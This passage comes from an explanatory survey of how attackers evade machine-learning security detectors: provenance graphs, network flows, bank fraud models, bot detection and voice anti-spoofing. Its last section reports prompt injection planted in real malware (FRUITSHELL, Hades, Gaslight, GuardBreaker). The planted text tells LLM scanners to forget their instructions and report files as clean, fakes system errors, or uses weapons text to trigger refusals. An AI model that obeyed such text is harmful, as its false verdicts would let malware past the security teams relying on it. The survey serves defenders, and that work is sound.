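Newer host detectors use a *provenance graph*, which records how processes, files and network connections affect one another. If a browser downloads a program that starts and contacts a server, the graph links these events even if they happen hours apart. Padding should be less useful against these detectors, because any harmless activity the intruder adds is also linked to the break-in.

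Graphs can contain millions of links, or *edges*, so detectors summarise them. Many cut a graph into small fragments, turn these into a fixed-length list of numbers, and compare it with lists from normal activity. Goyal, Han and colleagues exploited this method in *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023). Their simulated intruder starts a chain of extra processes and performs harmless activity at the end of it. If the chain is longer than a fragment can span, the fragments containing the harmless activity show no connection to the attack.

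The intruder then chooses harmless activity to suit the detector's summary. Unicorn, for example, measures how common each kind of fragment is. If 100 of 1,000 fragments are suspicious, adding 9,000 ordinary ones reduces the suspicious share from 10% to 1%. ProvDetector examines the 20 rarest paths through the graph and raises an alarm if at least three look abnormal. The researchers found a harmless path that was rarer than the attack's paths but that the detector still treated as normal. Adding 18 copies pushed most of the attack's paths out of the 20 rarest.

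| Detector | What it summarises | Edges added, browser recordings | Edges added, military exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot | All fragments, counted equally | 300,000 | 80,000 |
| Unicorn | How common each kind of fragment is | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| ProvDetector | The 20 rarest paths | 9,000 | 10,000 |

These additions hid every attack. They were small compared with the activity in the military exercise, which had about 4.8 million edges, but in the browser recordings, 300,000 edges roughly equalled an entire normal recording. A better choice of fragments later reduced the number needed against StreamSpot to 40,000. Goyal and colleagues also evaded two other detectors.

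The 100% success rate is based on few distinct attacks. The browser data consisted of one attack recorded 100 times, and the researchers used only one attack from the exercise. Most of the tests also added edges to recorded graphs rather than running live attacks. The researchers did run a live attack on a virtual machine, in which a script visited legitimate websites to create the harmless activity. This attack evaded all three detectors in the table when the intruder could read the computer's logs. An intruder who had to guess which sites the user normally visited still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn, but had only partial success against ProvDetector.

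Later detectors classify individual processes and files, so harmless activity elsewhere in the graph affects their results less. Two have done well against Goyal and colleagues' attack. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) reported that adding 1,000 to 5,000 edges reduced accuracy modestly and left the malicious activity visible. *ProvAgent* (2026) reported stable detection using the attack's published code. However, both tests used an attack designed for older detectors, and the first added fewer edges than that attack had originally needed.

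An attack designed for the newer detectors worked much better. In *A Context is Worth a Thousand Lies*, Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban look for a harmless process or file that resembles each malicious one and that the detector confidently accepts, then copy its interactions. In their example, a malicious updater loads the same system library as a legitimate Windows script program. Across four detectors, the attack lowered the detection rate for malicious items by an average of 59% and added about a seventh as many edges as earlier methods. It works best for an intruder who knows which detector the company uses and can train a copy of it.

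One possible defence ties each event to the action that originally caused it, so that a long chain of processes can't hide the connection. *SoK* (2026), a review of host detection, describes a detector called R-CAID that does this. The review also warns that an intruder who can delete or falsify log records may not need mimicry. Replacing machine learning with written rules wouldn't prevent evasion either, because small changes to commands get past many public detection rules.

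### What can an attacker change in network traffic?

Some simple network detectors learn how often each byte value occurs in the contents of normal packets. Polymorphic blending attacks, introduced in 2006, apply mimicry to these detectors. The attacker re-encodes the malicious bytes and adds padding until the frequencies look normal, though limits on packet length restrict the padding. The packet also has to carry code that decodes the attack on the victim's computer, and this code is harder to disguise.

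Many machine-learning detectors classify *flows* and don't use the contents of packets. A flow is the series of packets exchanged in one connection. Its features include its duration, the number and size of packets in each direction, and the time between packets.

An attacker can pad packets, send extra ones or wait longer between them, but each change affects several features. Suppose an infected computer sends ten 100-byte packets over two seconds. Padding one packet to 500 bytes raises the largest packet size from 100 to 500, the average from 100 to 140, the standard deviation from 0 to 120, and the data rate from 500 to 700 bytes per second. As with edits to malware, these side effects can make the attack easier to detect.

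The attacker cannot directly control the victim's replies, which determine the features for traffic in the other direction. Protocol rules also limit what the attacker can change. The receiving computer discards a packet whose header gives the wrong length, and changing the destination address sends the attack to the wrong place. Padding the contents can be harmless in some attacks but break one that depends on an exact database command.

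### The dispute over practical attacks

Most research on evading network detectors avoids these difficulties by editing the table of feature values directly. A common method, the fast gradient sign method, changes every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the model's error $J$:

$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

Gradient-based attacks, including iterative versions that take smaller steps, can evade a detector completely, but *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that real intruders could rarely carry them out. An outsider can't edit the feature table, usually doesn't know which features the detector uses, and can't calculate the gradient without access to the model. Network detectors also report to the company's security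 staff, so an outsider can't easily query them. An intruder who did control the detector could simply try different changes until one worked.

This is a strong objection to attacks on feature tables, but it is less reassuring about intruders who can test their traffic on their own copy of a commercial product. elShehaby and Matrawy reply that differences between installations would make what intruders learn this way unreliable, but they didn't measure how unreliable.

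In an experiment that first appeared in 2023, they tested how quickly an attacker's knowledge of a model goes out of date. They trained three detectors on a public dataset of simulated attacks and normal traffic and retrained them daily on a mix of old and new data. The attacker had the gradients of the first day's model and could change the feature values directly. The table shows the share of malicious traffic detected under projected gradient descent, an iterative attack.

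| Detector | Before the attack | Same day | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional neural network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Ordinary retraining made the old attacks much less effective, even though the new training data contained no attack samples. The support vector machine's full recovery is surprising, because a linear model retrained on partly the same data would often keep similar weights. The experiment covered only three days of one dataset, and the attacker never updated the attack. Daily retraining also exposes the detector to poisoning and needs fresh labels, which the dataset supplied but a company would have to produce.

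### Are simpler detectors harder to evade?

In a second study, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) asked whether a network detector could resist attacks without any special defence. They tested about 2,200 neural network configurations on a corrected version of the same dataset, varying the numbers of layers and features and other design choices. The attacker again had full knowledge of the model and edited feature values.

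Networks with more layers were easier to fool, and networks with more features generally were too. However, networks with 12 features were sometimes easier to fool than those with 30, because the attack then changed only the most important features. The best design had one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Under the strongest attack, fewer than 30% of its verdicts flipped. By comparison, after adversarial training, networks with four or five hidden layers and all 123 features had more than half of their verdicts flipped when they used ReLU units, and almost all when they used two other kinds of unit.

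Part of the advantage of having fewer features comes from how the test limits the attacker. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, changing each feature by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

If the weights average 0.1 in magnitude and $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the attacker can shift the score by 1.5 with 30 features and by 6.15 with 123. A real intruder can't change every feature by the same amount, and removing a feature that nobody could change in real traffic wouldn't make evasion harder.

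elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the benefit of ReLU units to "gradient masking", which means that the gradient is often zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. This can hide a weakness without removing it, so an attack that doesn't use the target's gradients might still succeed. The success rate also counted benign traffic that the detector wrongly flagged after the attack. And because the comparison changed the number of layers, the number of features and the training method all at once, it can't establish that the simple design is better than adversarial training. The small model did have practical advantages, though. Without an attack, its F1 score was 0.995, and it trained in about 8 seconds, compared with more than 30 for the largest networks without adversarial training.

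### Attacks that alter real packets

A few researchers have modified the traffic itself. elShehaby and Matrawy describe a 2024 attack by Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi that adds between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets from an infected computer and corrects the checksums so the packets remain valid. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector or feedback from it. The attack doesn't rely on the model's gradients, so retraining probably wouldn't stop it. But blind changes are unreliable, since some have no significant effect on detection and others make malicious traffic easier to detect.

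Adv-Bot, a 2023 attack by Debicha and colleagues, uses more carefully chosen changes to disguise the traffic of a botnet, a group of infected computers under an attacker's control. It changes the duration of connections, the number of packets and the amount of data. The attacker designs these changes against a surrogate model, then applies them to real packets. This requires no queries, but the researchers assumed that the attacker had half of the detector's training data. An intruder could record some of a company's traffic from an infected computer, but would be unlikely to obtain that much labelled data.

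## How are fraud, bot and biometric checks deceived?

An attacker with a customer's stolen bank password can log in and request a transfer without malware or unusual network traffic. The bank has to decide whether this ordinary login and request came from the customer. Social networks have the same problem with fake accounts, and voice and face checks have it with synthetic speech and images. In each case the attacker supplies the sample that the classifier judges. If the classifier wrongly rejects a real customer, that customer loses access to their money or account.

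### What a bank's fraud detector measures

Fraud detectors judge a payment mainly by comparing it with the customer's past payments. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) used features such as the payment's amount, the number and total value of transfers in the past hour, day and month, and whether the customer had paid this recipient or used this internet address before.

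If a customer made 18 transfers averaging €100 in the past month, a fraudulent transfer of €2,500 raises the monthly total from €1,800 to €4,300 and the average transfer from €100 to about €226. It also goes to a new recipient, usually a "money mule" who passes the money on. The fraudster can choose a smaller amount or a better time, but can't alter the earlier transfers or make the recipient familiar.

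The inverse feature-mapping problem arises here too, because often no real money transfer would produce the totals and averages that fool the model. Attacks borrowed from image research also transferred badly. When the researchers let an imaginary insider edit the features directly, two of these attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of the results transferred.

### Stealing money with only the amount and the timing

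Carminati and colleagues designed an attack that changes only the amount and time of each transfer. The attacker has infected the victim's device or stolen their login details, knows their last month of transfers, and has an old set of transactions on which to train a surrogate for the bank's fraud detector. The attacker tests possible transfers on the surrogate at times when the hourly, daily, weekly and monthly totals change, and makes only those it classifies as legitimate.

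The test used about a million real transfers from one banking group. The data contained no known fraud, so the researchers added artificial frauds designed with the bank's experts. Each detector flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, about as many as the bank's staff could check. The attacker tried to steal from each victim through 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The ranges in the table cover these three plans for an attacker who knew nothing about the detector.

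| Detector | Ordinary frauds detected before the attack | Attack transfers that escaped | Victims for whom the bank detected the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 94% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 90% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Neural network | 87% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Logistic regression | 46% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
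| Banksealer, in use at the bank | 12% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

The last column matters most to a fraudster, because one detected transfer can lead the bank to block the account and call the police. Against the random forest, more than 60% of the €2,500 transfers went undetected, but the bank noticed 93% of the attacks because each involved so many transfers. Attacks that used five large transfers were safer, though the bank still noticed 68% of them.

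The bottom two rows provide little evidence about evasion, since those detectors missed most frauds anyway. Banksealer also ran with the bank's own settings, which mainly treated foreign transactions as suspicious, while the researchers tuned the other detectors to their data.

Knowing which features the detector used barely helped the attacker. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, every transfer escaped detection, but the choice of detector still affected how much the attacker could steal. With payments of €15,000, the attacker stole €7.7 million from 320 victims against the random forest and €23.2 million against logistic regression.

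The attacker's surrogate model was built from the same bank's older data, which would be hard to obtain. A real bank also has labelled frauds and can retrain more often than the researchers did. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of such attacks and noted that confidentiality keeps researchers from sharing results, so it is hard to know how typical these figures are.

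### The attacker gets feedback first

A bank often learns about its detector's mistakes late. Many card frauds come to light only when the cardholder notices a strange payment and disputes it, which can take weeks or months. Until then, the payment looks legitimate in the bank's records, and a model trained on those records learns to treat similar payments as safe. When the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

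A fraudster learns within seconds whether a payment went through and can use each refusal to adjust the next attempt. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment data, describes one history in which the first refusal led to an attempt with a new card on the same device and internet address. After a second refusal, both the card and the device changed, but the address stayed the same. In a cluster of 374 histories, most of them showing this kind of evasion, the median gap between a response and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, compared with 22.8 hours outside the cluster. About 96% of these new attempts were at the same merchant, compared with 71% outside the cluster.

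A detector could look for this haste, but honest customers also try a second card when the first one fails, and the evasive and legitimate histories overlapped. Other fraudsters "warm" an account by building up normal-looking activity before misusing it. This defeats a rule against fast retries, but it takes time for every account.

### Features that are expensive to fake

A spammer can fake a social network account's profile text, stated age and photo with almost no effort. Behaviour is harder to disguise, because an account that posts as slowly as a normal user also sends less spam. *TIES* (2020) describes a Facebook model that uses the sequence of interactions between accounts, posts, pages and groups. Years of ties to real users are even harder to fake, because other people have to accept the friend requests and keep using their own accounts normally.

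*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that Facebook built around the difference between "direct" features, which describe an account itself, and "deep" features, which describe the things linked to it. The number of friend requests an account sends is a direct feature. The average number sent by its friends is a deep feature, and an attacker can't change it much without controlling many of those friends.

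The system usually looks two steps out from an account, for example to friends of friends, and also follows links to groups, photos, devices and internet addresses. It summarises this data with averages, percentiles and similar statistics, which gives more than 20,000 features per account. To limit computation, it uses at most 50 neighbours for each feature and draws a new random sample each time it checks the account.

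The classifier uses no direct features. In an earlier experiment, a spam model relied so heavily on whether a user had posted a link that it flagged almost everyone who did. Spammers could also have evaded it by putting the web address inside a picture.

Labels were a bottleneck here too, because reviewers look at hundreds of signals before judging an account. Their labels take so long to arrive that Facebook saw little benefit in updating the model continuously. Xu and colleagues first trained a neural network on more than 30 million accounts that users, simple rules or investigations of earlier attacks had marked as abusive, plus a large sample of presumed normal accounts. In a sample that was checked, these rough labels were 90–95% accurate. The network reduced the thousands of features to 32 numbers, and the researchers then trained a small set of decision trees on 240,000 human-labelled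 accounts.

Among accounts that had passed Facebook's earlier checks, the system detected 50% of the abusive ones with 95% precision. A model using only direct behavioural features never reached that precision. Half of the accounts in this test set were abusive. If the precision figure refers to that mix, the false positive rate was about 2.6%. At that rate, on a network where 5% of accounts are abusive, only about half of the accounts it flagged would be abusive.

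Precision stayed above 97% during a month of real use, so Facebook was probably using a stricter threshold that caught fewer accounts. The system reduced the estimated share of abusive accounts from 5.2% to 3.8% that month, a 27% drop.

Attackers had adapted to some earlier detectors within hours, but this one's detection held steady for the month the researchers measured, and they knew of no reports of adaptation since its launch. A month is short, though, and might miss attackers who warm up accounts for longer before abusing them. The system is also weaker on accounts with few connections, because they provide less data.

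At 97% precision, 3 million of every 100 million flagged accounts belong to people who did nothing wrong. Facebook lets flagged users pass a verification challenge or ask for a human review. Xu and colleagues also considered an attacker who gets a victim flagged by surrounding them with fake friends. The victim would have to accept many of the fake accounts' friend requests, because unanswered and rejected ones don't count. Xu and colleagues also removed age, gender and country from the model so that a wave of fake accounts claiming to be young wouldn't make real young people look suspicious.

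### Bots driven by language models

Language models have made the easily faked features even easier to fake, because a bot can now write varied, personal posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports that such bots make existing detectors noticeably less effective, because those detectors relied on a bot's language and habits staying fairly constant. Detectors that use language models can also be deceived. Orenstein (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, reduced their accuracy by up to 48% with two attacks on how they interpret meaning and context. A combination of several models kept 86% accuracy under strong attacks.

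Early language-model bots were still easy to spot from their connections. They treated all their contacts alike and stayed in small, isolated groups, whereas almost all human users of a large network are linked in one connected group. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, trained bots to avoid both patterns. The training data included chains of up to six follows between real Twitter users, with a short explanation of why each user might follow the next. The bots then built similar chains between separate groups and interacted more with close contacts than with distant ones.

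In tests on a simulated network of 1,000 human and 1,000 bot accounts, detectors that analyse text and those that analyse connections both became much worse at telling bots from humans.

This doesn't yet undermine Facebook's approach. The simulation created whatever follow links the bots chose, and following someone is easy on most platforms. The experiment didn't test the harder task of getting thousands of real people to follow back or accept a friend request.

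### The matcher and the anti-spoofing classifier

A voice or face check usually needs separate models for two tasks. The *matcher* compares a new sample with one the customer gave when enrolling and decides whether both come from the same person. The *anti-spoofing classifier* decides whether the sample comes from a live person. A good imitation of the customer's voice should pass the matcher, because the matcher checks whether the voice sounds like the customer's.

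In a *presentation attack*, the attacker shows a fake to the sensor, for example by playing a recording to a microphone or holding a photo or mask in front of a camera. In an *injection attack*, the attacker bypasses the sensor and feeds a digital file into the software. An injected file carries no trace of a loudspeaker, screen or mask, so a classifier can't detect it by checking for those traces.

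Researchers usually measure anti-spoofing by the *equal error rate*, which *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) found to be the main measure in published work. Suppose the classifier accepts samples that score at least $t$. Raising $t$ lets fewer fakes through but rejects more real people. The equal error rate is the error at the threshold $t^*$ where the two shares are the same:

$$\text{EER}=\text{share of fakes accepted at }t^*=\text{share of real samples rejected at }t^*$$

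A classifier with a low error rate can still reject many real customers. If 100 of a million calls to a bank are fake, a classifier with an equal error rate of 1.32% would miss one or two fakes and reject about 13,200 real callers at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. The bank could reject fewer real callers by accepting more fakes, but the equal error rate isn't enough to calculate how many more.

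### The ASVspoof challenges

The 1.32% is a real result from ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015. Before then, most researchers tested their classifiers on their own recordings, with only a few kinds of fake. *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019) describes how the organisers gave everyone the same training recordings and kept the answers for the final test secret until the contest ended. The early contests left out the matcher to keep the task simple.

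The first contest used synthetic speech and converted speech, which is one person's voice changed by software into another's. Later contests added replayed recordings. The 2021 contest had three tasks, and entrants received no new training data for its harder test. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) reports that the best entry had an error rate of 1.32% on synthetic and converted speech in the authentication task. On the new deepfake task, which had no matcher to protect, entries did well on the trial data but notably worse on the final test. The organisers blamed overfitting, meaning that the classifiers had learned details of the trial data that didn't apply to the final test.

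The ASVspoof 5 contest, held in 2024, replaced studio recordings with speech that volunteers had recorded in varied conditions. It had eight kinds of fake for training, eight for tuning and 16 for the final test, according to *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2024). The final test contained 138,688 real and 542,086 fake recordings, according to *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026). Many recordings had gone through the compression used for phone calls and storage. The organisers also included adversarial attacks for the first time, tuning fakes against surrogate matchers and anti-spoofing classifiers.

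*ASVspoof 5* (2024) reports that leading systems from recent years did relatively poorly on this test. Most entries beat them, some by a wide margin, so training for the new conditions helped. The results also showed a problem with calibration. The equal error rate uses a threshold chosen using the correct labels, but a bank has to set its threshold beforehand. This can be difficult even when a classifier ranks recordings well, because its scores may be poorly calibrated.

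*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cautions that the volunteer recordings in ASVspoof 5 can have unreliable labels, and that the results are harder to reproduce because the organisers disclosed only part of how they made some of the attacks.

### Breaking voice authentication

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner attacked the whole system, using a simulated bank that asked callers to say a random phrase. The caller had to pass a matcher, an anti-spoofing classifier and a speech-to-text check that the words were right. The attacker had enough recordings of the victim to train a voice synthesiser, estimated in the paper at about 15 minutes of audio, and learned only whether each attempt had succeeded.

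Unaltered synthetic speech passed the five target matchers 60–100% of the time but the 14 anti-spoofing classifiers only about 2–4% of the time. The researchers suspected that the classifiers relied on superficial differences, such as the unnaturally clean silences between synthetic words and the balance of high and low frequencies. They changed these features without making the voice sound like someone else. The classifiers then accepted 12–66% of the samples, and the matchers still accepted most of them.

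Another test supports the explanation about silence. A classifier that kept the silences but ignored high frequencies had an equal error rate of about 2%. When the researchers removed the silences, the same type of classifier had a rate of 24%, even without an attack.

The study is best known for a success rate of 99% within six attempts, which the University of Waterloo's *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* attributes to some of the less sophisticated systems. Against the strongest anti-spoofing classifier, the figure was 16–43%, depending on the matcher. Nobody observed six attempts in a row, though. The researchers estimated the chance $p$ of passing all three checks once, then calculated the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts as

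$$1-(1-p)^n$$

$p$ was about 54% for the 99% result and about 3% for the 16% result. The formula assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but samples from the same synthesiser imitating the same victim probably tend to fail together. In the extreme case, six attempts would be no better than one. The single-attempt figures are therefore safer to rely on, but they come from 474 high-quality fakes that the researchers picked by ear from a 2019 collection. This left out poor fakes, but also anything made with newer synthesisers.

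In the main attack, the attacker injects the audio into a banking app on a modified phone and may need the victim's PIN. Calling the bank requires neither a modified phone nor a PIN, but the phone network removes high frequencies and distorts the sound. Over the phone, the strongest classifier accepted 6% of the altered samples, compared with 1.5% of unaltered fakes. The other seven classifiers that worked on phone audio accepted 22–57%.

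Human listeners weren't a dependable backup. In a small test, 20 people judged whether pairs of voice samples came from different speakers. They correctly said yes 50% of the time when a real sample was paired with an altered fake, and 30% of the time when the fake was unaltered, so the alterations made the fakes easier for people to notice. When both samples were real and came from the same person, they wrongly said yes 18% of the time.

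The study also tested Amazon's Voice ID, which had no anti-spoofing classifier at the time, and its matcher accepted 65% of the altered fakes. Amazon added an anti-spoofing classifier after Kassis and Hengartner reported this. *Spectral Masking and Interpolation Attack (SMIA)* (2025) presents another black-box attack on matchers and anti-spoofing classifiers. As a defense, *Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (2025) tunes the two models together, since the bank needs their combined decision to be right.

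A bank could also allow fewer attempts. By the researchers' formula, allowing one attempt instead of six would reduce the attacker's chance from 16% to 3% in the best-protected case. But real callers fail too, because of a cold or a bad line. If the system rejects real callers 5% of the time, allowing a single attempt would lock out one in 20. Allowing three would lock out one in 8,000 if the failures were independent, but a customer with a cold may well fail all three.

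## Can text hidden in malware or phishing mislead language models?

Many security teams now ask a large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether a suspicious file is malicious. These models can often work out what scrambled code is meant to do and explain it in plain English, which fixed rules can't. Attackers have responded by adding text to malware for the models to read.

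### Why a model may obey the file it is judging

A typical pipeline first extracts readable text from the file. For a script, this is the source code, including comments. Compilers discard comments, so a compiled program yields only the text strings stored in it and, if the pipeline includes a decompiler, an approximate reconstruction of the code. The pipeline then places this text in a prompt after the operator's instructions, and the model returns a verdict.

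The model receives all of this as a single run of text. The operator can mark where the file begins, and developers train models to prioritize the operator's instructions, but neither measure guarantees that the model will keep the file separate from those instructions. If a sentence in the file looks like an instruction, the model may follow it, which is called *prompt injection*. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes text that someone typed into a web form.

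Prompt injection avoids most of the difficulty of altering a program. Text in a comment never runs, so it can't break the malware, and the attacker can write it without a surrogate model or any knowledge of the detector's features. But the text has to be readable to have any effect, so defenders can read it too.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes set-ups in which the model operates the analyst's tools and sometimes has permission to run commands on a computer. In these set-ups, a model that followed instructions hidden in a malicious file could do direct damage as well as give a wrong verdict.

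### Claiming that the file is harmless

The simplest injected text instructs the model to report that a file is clean. In early June 2025, someone uploaded a half-finished program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained text instructing any model that read it to forget its earlier instructions, act as a calculator and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the file on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis instead of following the injected instructions.

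A cruder attempt that spread further appeared in FRUITSHELL, a short Windows script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a two-line comment, addressed to AI models, falsely claiming that the script only generates prime numbers and needs no analysis. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the security group Cisco Talos found exact copies of the comment in nine other scripts over the next 15 months. Those scripts came from at least four actors, and none was a variant of FRUITSHELL. The copying is weak evidence that the comment works, because pasting two lines takes almost no effort.

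Talos has confirmed four malware families that contain text meant to influence AI analysis, with 84 samples collected between January 2025 and July 2026. It found them by searching for such text, so the count can't show what share of all malware contains it.

In June 2026, attackers used the technique in a large attack on software developers, planting credential-stealing malware in packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) reports 37 package files across 19 packages. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, named this the Hades campaign and found instructions above the scrambled code for any model to ignore what followed and report the package as verified and clean. StepSecurity warned that this could mislead scanners that don't separate the file from their own instructions, but didn't report testing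 it on one.

### Provoking a refusal

The Hades attackers also tried to stop models from answering at all. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an analysis of the same malware's opening comment, which contained fake system instructions and material about nuclear and biological weapons that AI companies' safety rules forbid. If a model refuses to continue and the pipeline treats the missing verdict as "nothing found", the malware gets through.

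A model that refuses to analyze a file can't also report it as harmless, so the aims of causing a refusal and getting a harmless verdict partly conflict. But an attacker who doesn't know which model will read the file may gain by trying both.

Cohen, a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a sample of the same family of worms from npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. The file opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Cohen gave it to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces and a coding agent, and ran Qwen locally. Claude refused every time. Gemini refused through its programming interface but identified the malware in its chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the injected text and the malicious code.

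In the blocked cases, Claude and Gemini had often begun a correct analysis before a separate safety filter replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model wouldn't help if the same filter still interrupted it. Attackers may put the text at the top to stop a scanner that reads the file in order, but a filter that checks the whole file would react to the text wherever it appeared.

This is direct evidence that refusals can block analysis, but it comes from one file and general-purpose models, not a security product. Cohen didn't report testing the file without its opening text. Safety filters can react to malware too, so the code itself may have caused some of the refusals. The results will change as companies adjust their filters.

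ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a simpler version in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon, while the rest of the script downloaded a program that installs further malware. UAC-0099's earlier malware checked for analysis tools on the victim's computer, so the group probably added the comment to hinder AI analysis as well. According to BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026), public reports don't identify any model or product that the script got past.

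### Fake errors and floods of text

Gaslight, a backdoor for Apple computers, contains 38 fake system messages that make the analysis appear to be failing. The messages are about expired credentials, full disks, lack of memory and repeated failures. A model working as an agent might mistake them for real messages from its own software and stop early or cut its report short. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

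The attackers surrounded the messages with markers like those that analysis software uses to separate a file from the operator's instructions. A model could therefore treat the file as finished and the messages as coming from a trusted source. Earlier samples used a single block of injected text.

SentinelLABS examined Gaslight without running it and didn't report testing its fake messages on a language model. On 23 June 2026, a month after someone uploaded the file to VirusTotal, none of the service's static engines detected it. The fake messages probably don't explain this, since they could only affect engines that use a language model, and new malware often goes undetected at first. Moonlock's *New Gaslight malware uses prompt injection to evade AI analysis* later reported that 29 vendors detected a sample.

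ESET describes another attacker's npm package, whose main file repeated a short phrase of agreement tens of thousands of times before the malicious script. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a pipeline that truncates long files to fit would cut off the script. A byte classifier that reads only the first 100 KB of a program has the same weakness.

### How often does injected text work?

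In Talos's tests, the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. This success rate is far too low for an attacker who needs a particular file to get through, but it is useful to one who spreads thousands of copies or has other ways to evade detection.

Repeating the analysis would help if the runs failed independently. Suppose a pipeline clears a file only when three separate runs all find it harmless. The attacker's chance would then fall to

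$$0.35^3\approx 0.04$$

or about 4%. In practice, text that misleads a model once is more likely to mislead it again, so the real chance would be higher. Using three different models should make the failures less alike. It would also add false alarms, because any one of the models could block a harmless file. If each wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, the combined rate could reach 3%.

None of the reports on FRUITSHELL, Hades, Gaslight or GuardBreaker identifies a commercial product that failed because of the injected text. This is only mildly reassuring, because researchers write about the samples they catch, and a vendor whose scanner had been misled by such text would have little reason to announce it.

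### False descriptions and phishing pages

An attacker can also mislead a model without giving it instructions. For example, a function that uploads stolen passwords could have a name and comment that describe it as a backup of the user's settings. Telling the model to treat the file purely as evidence doesn't solve this, because the false name and comment are part of the evidence. The model has to check them against what the code does.

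That check is easy for FRUITSHELL, which contains no code for generating prime numbers. It is much harder if the malicious part is encrypted or arrives later from a server, because the file may then contain nothing that contradicts the description. Decompiled code offers fewer textual clues, because compilation removes comments and often the names the programmer chose. But stored strings survive, and an attacker can fill them with misleading text.

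Language models were vulnerable to this kind of deception in Orenstein's tests of social media bot detection. It is unclear how much this vulnerability would extend to code, because an author's claims about a program can be checked against its behaviour, while a social media profile offers no such check.

The code of a phishing page can also contain comments and invisible text that only a scanner will read, like the white-on-white words in early spam. A detector could avoid this by giving the model only what a visitor would see, but attackers can manipulate that too. Slow-loading logos, for example, got most pages past PhishLLM. PhishLang, which reads a page's code, withstood most of its developers' attacks.

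### Handling hostile text

Fetterman, Cohen and SentinelLABS all advise treating everything in a sample as evidence, never as instructions. The operator puts the file inside a marked block and tells the model that any requests inside it are material to analyse. However, a sample can include imitation markers, as Gaslight does. An operator could make the real markers harder to imitate by choosing a new random one for each file, but the model might still follow a persuasive sentence inside the block.

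Removing comments from scripts before giving them to the model would have kept out the injected text in FRUITSHELL and GuardBreaker. It would also remove genuine comments that help explain the code, and it wouldn't affect strings in compiled programs such as Gaslight. SentinelLABS recommends being ready to keep hostile content out of the model altogether.

A marked block doesn't prevent refusals if a separate safety filter checks the whole prompt. Zscaler and Cohen therefore recommend that a pipeline never treat a refusal as a clean verdict. It should send the file to a sandbox, another kind of scanner or a human analyst. This closes the gap that GuardBreaker tries to exploit, but it gives attackers a way to waste defenders' time. If a pipeline handles 100,000 files a day and an attacker can make 1% of them trigger refusals, defenders have 1,000 extra files to examine each day. Some harmless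 software may also trigger refusals because of its subject. The Hades attackers targeted packages for bioinformatics, a field in which text about dangerous organisms may be legitimate.

Injected text can also help defenders find malware. Talos searches for it, and a rule that matches FRUITSHELL's comment exactly would catch every script that copied it. Rewording the comment would defeat that rule, but a language model can look for the intent behind the words, as several did in Cohen's test. The main risk is false positives, because ordinary software now often contains instructions for AI coding assistants, and security researchers publish examples of prompt injection. An instruction for a malware scanner to skip the file is much more suspicious than instructions to an AI model in general.

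Such text doesn't affect other forms of analysis. In the sample that Claude refused to analyse, the package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe code and shouldn't need to run anything. Yet it launched a script during installation, unpacked and executed a large scrambled string, and required Bun, a program for running JavaScript. A scanner can check for all of these without using a language model.

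## How can training data be corrupted?

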